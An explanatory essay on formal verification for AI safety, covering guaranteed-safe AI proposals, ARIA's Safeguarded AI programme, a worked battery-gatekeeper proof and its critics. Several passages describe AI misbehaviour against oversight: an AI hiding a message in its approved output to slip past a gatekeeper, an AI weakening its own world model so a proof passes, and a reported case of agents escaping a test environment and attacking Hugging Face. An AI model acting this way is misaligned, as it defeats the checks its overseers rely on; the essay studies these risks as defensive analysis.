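### Bugs at the edge of a proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three software systems that coordinate work across several computers. Developers had proved the central parts of each system correct with computer-checked proofs. The researchers still found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

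Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the unproved code that connected the proved part to the rest of the computer, such as its network and files. Three were in the specifications, so the proofs established the wrong property or an incomplete one. The other two were in the verification tools. None of the 16 was in the proved protocols, which is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. A tester with limited time should therefore start with the connections between proved and unproved parts.

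### Following the proof to the machine

Anyone who claims a proof of safety should list the parts that the proof assumes are correct. For a certified classifier in a car, the list might look like this.

| Trusted part | What could go wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Image preparation | Resizing turns a small change at the camera into a larger one at the network's input | Include this step in the proof, or measure its effect |
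| Network file | The developer retrains or compresses the network after verification | Compare the verified file with the one in the car |
| Arithmetic | The car's processor adds in a different order or with fewer digits | Allow for every permitted order and precision |
| Verifier | A bug produces a false proof | Run an independent checker on the proof |
| Brakes | They respond more slowly than the model assumes | Measure them at full load |

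A reader should then ask for the proof itself, in a form that another developer's program can check. Without it, the reader has to trust the whole verifier when it reports that a property is "proved". If the proof is too large to publish, an outside reviewer can still run the checker at the developer's site.

The network file is the easiest part to check, but also the easiest to overlook. Developers often compress a network before deployment by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. If the weights range from -1 to 1, this can change each one by about 0.0039. In a layer that adds 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, these changes could shift a result by as much as 3.9. Most of the changes would normally cancel out, but a certificate has to cover the worst case.

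An inspector can compare the two versions using a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from every byte of a file. The certificate should include the hash of the file the verifier examined, and the inspector should calculate the hash of the file in the car. If the hashes differ, the developer needs to verify the deployed file or prove that the changes preserve the certified property.

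## Guaranteed-safe AI proposals put to the same tests

Guaranteed-safe AI would go beyond robustness certificates, which cover the answers of one network, by proving properties of an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of proposals. It starts from the weakness of testing, which can find failures but cannot show that none remain. As an example, it notes that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

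### The definition and its levels

In the definition, a guaranteed-safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components.

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. It should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
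- The verifier guarantees that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or a result that holds only as computing time grows without limit.

One of their examples is an AI that translates C programs into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to behave the same as the C program and to lack certain security flaws. The world model consists of conditions on the program's inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. Other examples are far more ambitious, including household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate.

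Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A pool of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, compared with models that people made | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
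| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
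| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with a figure for what a finite search has left uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound limit on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

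A system can mix levels, for instance by combining a rigorous model of its sensors with a looser model of the people near it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, but their definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit. Those guarantees have the same weakness as theorems about an adaptive controller's eventual behavior.

### What the proponents promise

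Dalrymple and colleagues promise less than their title suggests. They describe the technical challenges as serious, recommend a portfolio that includes testing, and expect partial successes to be useful even if the most ambitious versions fail. They argue for "the necessity of this approach" in the abstract, but accept in the discussion that there may be other routes to quantitative guarantees.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) went further. They argued that it would soon be technically feasible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, that provably satisfies human requirements. They also called this approach "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". If "guarantees" means "proves", the second claim is nearly true by definition. The disputed claim is that such systems would soon be feasible. In a later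 talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds.

### ARIA's programme from 2024 to 2026

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) set out the original aim of using advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits in one application, such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple directed the programme. By April 2025 it had nine teams working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

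The plan then changed twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency cancelled an £18 million machine-learning strand in November 2025 because ordinary commercial models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. In 2026 it dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says this was because progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann had by then succeeded Dalrymple as director. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

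The results so far are mostly theory, tools and preparatory models. ARIA's project list, *Safeguarded AI*, includes 22 theory projects, seven of which had closed by August 2026. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Another, described in PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, developed a learning method for coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries, and showed how data centres could help steady the grid's frequency. PSAL Oxford says its project addresses the lack of safety guarantees for such learning methods, but it does not describe either result as proved safe.

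For the cybersecurity work, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for teams to build software with machine-checked proofs. In early December 2026, ARIA still promised on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, to name the first-round winners "in the coming months". ARIA has therefore not yet reported a deployed controller with the kind of guarantee the original plan described.

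### A battery and its gatekeeper

Grid batteries are a good test of the proposal because proponents chose the example and the physics is simple. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) suggests using AI to decide when to charge and discharge the batteries, under specifications like "always maintain Y minutes of backup power".

Suppose a town draws at most 10 megawatts and owns a battery that can store 20 megawatt-hours. The town wants 30 minutes of backup, which is 5 megawatt-hours. Each hour an AI proposes to buy or sell an amount of energy a, counted as positive when it buys. If the battery holds E now, the world model is

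next E = E + a + w, where w lies between -2 and 2

Here w is the error in the forecast of local use. The model does not predict w or give it a probability, but simply allows every value in the range. The gatekeeper approves a proposal only if

E + a ≥ 7

Since w is never below -2, the battery then holds at least 5 megawatt-hours an hour later. If it can always buy 2 megawatt-hours in an hour, some proposal is always acceptable, so the proof covers every future hour.

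In the battery example, only the gatekeeper's one-line rule needs a proof, so the proof doesn't involve the AI. This answers one objection in Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model has far too many parameters for anyone to reason about formally, and that treating its rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant. Proponents replied that they don't seek proofs about large models' weights.

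### Is it the property that people want?

The town asked for 30 minutes of backup at all times, but the proof covers only the end of each hour. If the battery starts the hour at 5 megawatt-hours, with the local shortfall early in the hour and the purchase late, the reserve can dip to 3 megawatt-hours, or 18 minutes of backup. An engineer who reads the theorem will notice this and shorten the time step. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer for such cases, which is that an explicit specification lets regulators and the public find these gaps.

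The guaranteed-safe AI proposals have only a partial answer for broader properties. According to them, specifying "harmful" advice would require a very detailed world model, and people disagree about which borderline cases count as harmful. Substitutes that are easier to measure may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for them.

The property to be proved can easily shift during an argument, as it does with DNA synthesis. Dalrymple and colleagues list, among the easier tasks, machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens". Software could check an order against a fixed list. But one of their worked examples requires rejecting any sequence that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. Hatfield-Dodds said this kind of proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

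In a published response, proponents suggested a test that is narrower than a test for harm but broader than a check against a list. It would block any virus that encodes a protein that could help it enter a human cell. The proponents accept that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Even if biologists could carry out the test reliably, it would not cover every route to harm. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) points out that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

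### The critics on assumptions

Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, whereas AI acts in a physical world that nobody can describe completely. The lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars had formally verified software, but nobody proved that it would land. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent, which is a real gain but far from a guaranteed landing.

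Dickson also argues that to predict what a new virus does to people, researchers would have to simulate an entire human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Researchers would also need a detailed record of the body's starting state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes.

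Proponents reply that a safety proof needs a limit on what can happen, not an exact prediction. The battery example supports this, since its model contains nothing about why people switch on their kettles. Dickson's demand for complete simulation is therefore too strong. However, a limit is useful only if it is narrow enough to permit some action. Any limit that was certain to hold for a chatbot answer's effect on its reader would be wide enough to include serious harm, so a gatekeeper would have to block every answer.

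The published response largely accepts this. It restricts the approach to fields that scientists understand well and in which chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as grids and supply chains, and gives up on safe chatbots. This makes the proposal much more credible but also much narrower. Dickson thought that most of the AI threats of greatest concern involve people and other complex surroundings. Household robots and medical advice, both on the 2024 list of examples, fall at least partly outside the restricted version, as does almost everything that Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to do with AGI.

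Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general defences. One is that any AI that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so accurate enough models must be possible. But a model good enough to carry out one plan may be too incomplete to rule out every harmful one, and people may be unable to read it.

Their other defence is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds answered that this moves the problem without solving it, and that he would rather people study the threats directly. Both points are fair, since an explicit assumption can be tested but may still be false.

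### The ledger for the battery

Dalrymple writes that the AI would prove its actions safe "under all possible operating conditions". In the next paragraph he adds that the place of use must be consistent with the mathematical model. The ledger shows how much this requirement covers, even for one battery.

| Assumption | Stated? | Testable? | Who monitors it? | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
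| Forecast errors never exceed 2 megawatt-hours in an hour | Yes | Records can refute it but cannot confirm it for every future hour | The gatekeeper's operator, from meter readings | An error of 3 can leave 24 minutes of backup |
| The town never draws more than 10 megawatts | Yes | Yes, if a circuit breaker enforces it | The network operator | At 12 megawatts, the reserve lasts 25 minutes |
| The battery can buy 2 megawatt-hours in any hour | Yes | Yes, in normal conditions | The network operator | In a regional shortage there may be nothing to buy |
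| The meter shows the stored energy exactly | No | Yes, with a full discharge | Nobody, unless there is a second meter | A reading that is 1 too high can leave 24 minutes |
| The battery carries out the approved command | No | Yes, by comparing commands with measured power | The operator | It may sell energy that the gatekeeper meant to keep |
| Nobody tampers with the readings or commands | No | Only against attacks that testers think of | Security staff | An attacker can empty a battery that appears full |
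| Thirty minutes is enough | It is the specification | No, because it is a choice about risk | The regulator | The proof holds and a hospital still loses power |

Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by proposing that experts audit the model and that a monitor check its assumptions during operation. For a battery, engineers could fill the gaps in the ledger with ordinary equipment. The first row is harder, because nothing physical prevents a forecast error of 3.

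### Margins, costs and the baseline

Dalrymple and colleagues don't ask designers to state how far the model can be wrong before the guarantee fails. The battery has no margin for larger forecast errors, because an error of 2.1 already breaks the specification in the worst case. At least the backup shrinks gradually, by six minutes for each extra megawatt-hour of error. Grid frequency can fail more abruptly, because generators disconnect to protect themselves when it falls too far, which makes the shortage worse. A designer can create a margin by allowing for larger errors than anyone expects, but this costs money. If the range for w were -5 to 5, the gatekeeper would have to stop the AI from using 10 of the battery's 20 megawatt-hours.

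Allowing for the worst case weakens the economic argument for using AI to run the grid. Dalrymple says that Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand, partly because its staff can't see how close they are to a blackout and so keep extra plants running. But an AI that relies on a worst-case world model would also keep energy in reserve. It would save money only if the proved worst case is milder than the one operators now assume.

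The fair baseline is an ordinary trading program behind the same gatekeeper. It would have exactly the same guarantee, because the guarantee comes from the rule and the size of the battery. As with the filter in L1 adaptive control, the learned part should be credited only with what it adds, which here is profit. ARIA intends users to compare the programme's products with existing ones, but it has not published such a comparison for a grid controller.

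Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He adds that anyone can make a safe tool unsafe by putting it in a loop that asks for the next action and carries it out. On cost, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that developers would pay for specifications and verification methods once and reuse them for many systems. That is plausible for the methods but less so for the world model, which somebody must update whenever the grid changes. Tegmark's proposed law would deal with competition by forcing everyone to bear the cost. But ARIA itself judges that agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, which is a reason not to rely on such a law.

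### When the AI changes what it is modelling

The limit of 2 megawatt-hours presumably came from records made while people ran the battery. The errors may grow once an AI trades every hour, for example if neighbouring towns install the same software and all their batteries respond to the same prices at once. The limit would then be wrong even though the old records were accurate, as in Anderson's example of two plants that look alike until a more forceful controller acts on them.

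Dalrymple and colleagues tell designers to assume that conditions will shift. For example, once people are used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them. They propose a monitor that compares observations with the model and hands control to a trusted backup when the two disagree. They would also approve an AI only for a limited period, after which it stops or enters a safe mode unless it is approved again.

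This is a partial answer, because the monitor has to react before the harm occurs. If it waits for an error above 2, the battery might already hold less than 5 when it raises the alarm. If it reacts to errors above 1.5, it may warn while the reserve is intact, but the warning would still come too late if the error jumped suddenly from 1 to 3. The backup, which might stop all sales and buy 2 megawatt-hours every hour, also relies on the limit of 2.

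Another suggestion in the published response is to prove only that the backup can always recover from any state the AI might put the system in over the next two steps. This makes the proof much easier because it doesn't require predicting the AI's long-term behaviour, but the backup must then work in every state where the proof relies on it.

### What the probabilities refer to

The battery's proof contains no probabilities, but the world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest how to allow for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, they write, a proved policy should meet its specification over n steps with probability at least

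(1 - ε)ⁿ

If ε is one chance in 10,000 per hour, this is about 42 per cent over a year of 8,760 hours. The formula requires the limit ε to hold at each step, whatever happened earlier. If ε is only an average over all the ways the year might go, the guaranteed figure is 1 - nε, or about 12 per cent.

Dalrymple cites nuclear power, where standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to be below one in 10,000 per year. To meet that standard, a battery with hourly decisions would need an ε of about one in 88 million. Engineers would need about 30,000 years of error-free records, from one battery or spread over many similar ones, to show this with 95 per cent confidence from observation alone. The formula therefore gives a clear time horizon but no way to establish ε.

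Other versions of the proposal use a probability distribution over world models, so the resulting probability depends on a prior belief, as in the Bayesian bound on harm by Bengio and colleagues. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe combining redundant parts, on the stated condition that they fail independently. If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. If half of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as fog, both fail together at least once in 2,000 uses.

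### The parts that someone must trust

The proposal's best answer is the short, separate proof checker from the previous section. Dalrymple and colleagues say one can be written in a few hundred lines of code, and Tegmark puts it at 300 lines of Python. If a proof passes the checker, it doesn't matter who or what found it, a point ARIA also makes in its call for proposals ("speed from AI does not require trust in AI").

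There is also evidence that verified software can resist attack in real machines. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, skilled attackers struggled to hack vehicles with partly formally verified software, including a helicopter that carried people. ARIA wants to extend such proofs from the source code to the compiled program and eventually to the chip, because attackers can exploit any layer the proof leaves out.

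ARIA accepts that a specification may be incomplete, that attackers may do things the designers didn't consider, and that trusted parts may fail. It therefore plans to pay an independent team to attack each verified system for one week in every eight. This is a sound response to the limits of proof, and it tests the system that actually runs.

ARIA's case for verified software excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks of information. ARIA estimates that the kinds of attack the plan does cover cause 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime, so most of that cost would remain even if the plan succeeded completely.

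The AI could also hide a message in its approved output. Ten possible trades in each hour give 10²⁴ possible schedules for a day, so the choice of schedule can encode about 80 bits. The published response suggests requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only acceptable one, so that the AI can only give that answer or refuse. That would stop the AI from hiding a message in its choice of schedule, but a task with many good answers would need extra rules to pick one, and the gatekeeper would have to check that the AI had followed them.

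### When AI does the proving

The labor required used to be a strong argument against formal verification. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. Proponents replied that AI would soon do this work. Dickson doubted that AI would help enough before it was too late.

The proponents were right about finding proofs. ARIA's call describes a test with 12,504 formal specifications, in which off-the-shelf language models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one verification language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician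 just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

That success depended on conditions that don't hold for a grid controller. The hypothesis takes one sentence to state: every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-known ones, has real part one half. Mathematicians agreed on what it meant long before anyone proved it. The proof needed no world model because it concerns numbers. Nobody has to read 17 million lines of proof if the checker accepts them, but somebody would have to compare a world model of that length with the world.

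AI can still help with modelling by suggesting missing assumptions or looking for cases where a specification permits something people would reject. Ammann hopes to build tools for this, and writes that as proving grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". But no program can check a suggested limit on forecast errors the way Lean checks a proof. An AI that writes both the model and the proof could also make its task easier by assuming too little demand, and then the town would lose power even though the proof was correct.

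Ammann notes that it may not be feasible to find an explicit proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. The programme instead proposes training a second network to act as a certificate, much like the Lyapunov functions used for adaptive controllers, and then checking that this second network has the required properties. This makes the search easier, but the result still holds only for the equations used to describe the grid.

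### Safety as a universal claim

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) compares two events at OpenAI to explain why AI can succeed in mathematics while security fails. In October 2026, the company released about 700 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Three months earlier, its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, although engineers had tested and validated that environment. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a program checked them.

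The difference is in the form of the claim. "This theorem has a proof" is existential, so one checked proof settles it. "This program is safe" is universal because it means that no input can break the program, so one successful attack refutes it, but no number of failed attacks can establish it.

Kang and Kim prove that a better proposer doesn't remove this difference. Suppose an AI suggests a limited number of attacks on any given program, and the checker reports "unsafe" if one works and "safe" if none does. Every report of "unsafe" is correct. But the checker reports "safe" for infinitely many unsafe programs, however capable the AI is, because Turing's undecidability theorem rules out any procedure that sorts all programs correctly.

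This is a strong argument against treating failed attacks, including those by ARIA's attacking team, as proof of safety. It doesn't show that safety is unprovable, and Kang and Kim say that only a proof can establish it. The Riemann hypothesis is also a universal claim. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but the hypothesis remained unproven until Alpöge released a finite proof that covered every zero.

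Omohundro overstates what can be proved when he argues that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that holds for a system has a formal proof. The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every structure satisfying the chosen axioms. If one reliable set of axioms could prove the safety of every safe program, a computer could sort all programs into safe and unsafe by searching for an attack and a proof at the same time, which Turing proved impossible. So for any reliable set of axioms, some safe programs cannot be proved safe from those axioms.

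Turing's theorem concerns arbitrary programs with unlimited memory, but engineers can choose which programs they use. A controller with 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ states, a finite number that a computer could in principle check. It is more practical to choose a design that makes the proof easy. The proof for the battery's gatekeeper covers infinitely many hours with one line of arithmetic because the designer chose a rule that could be proved safe and accepted a lower profit.
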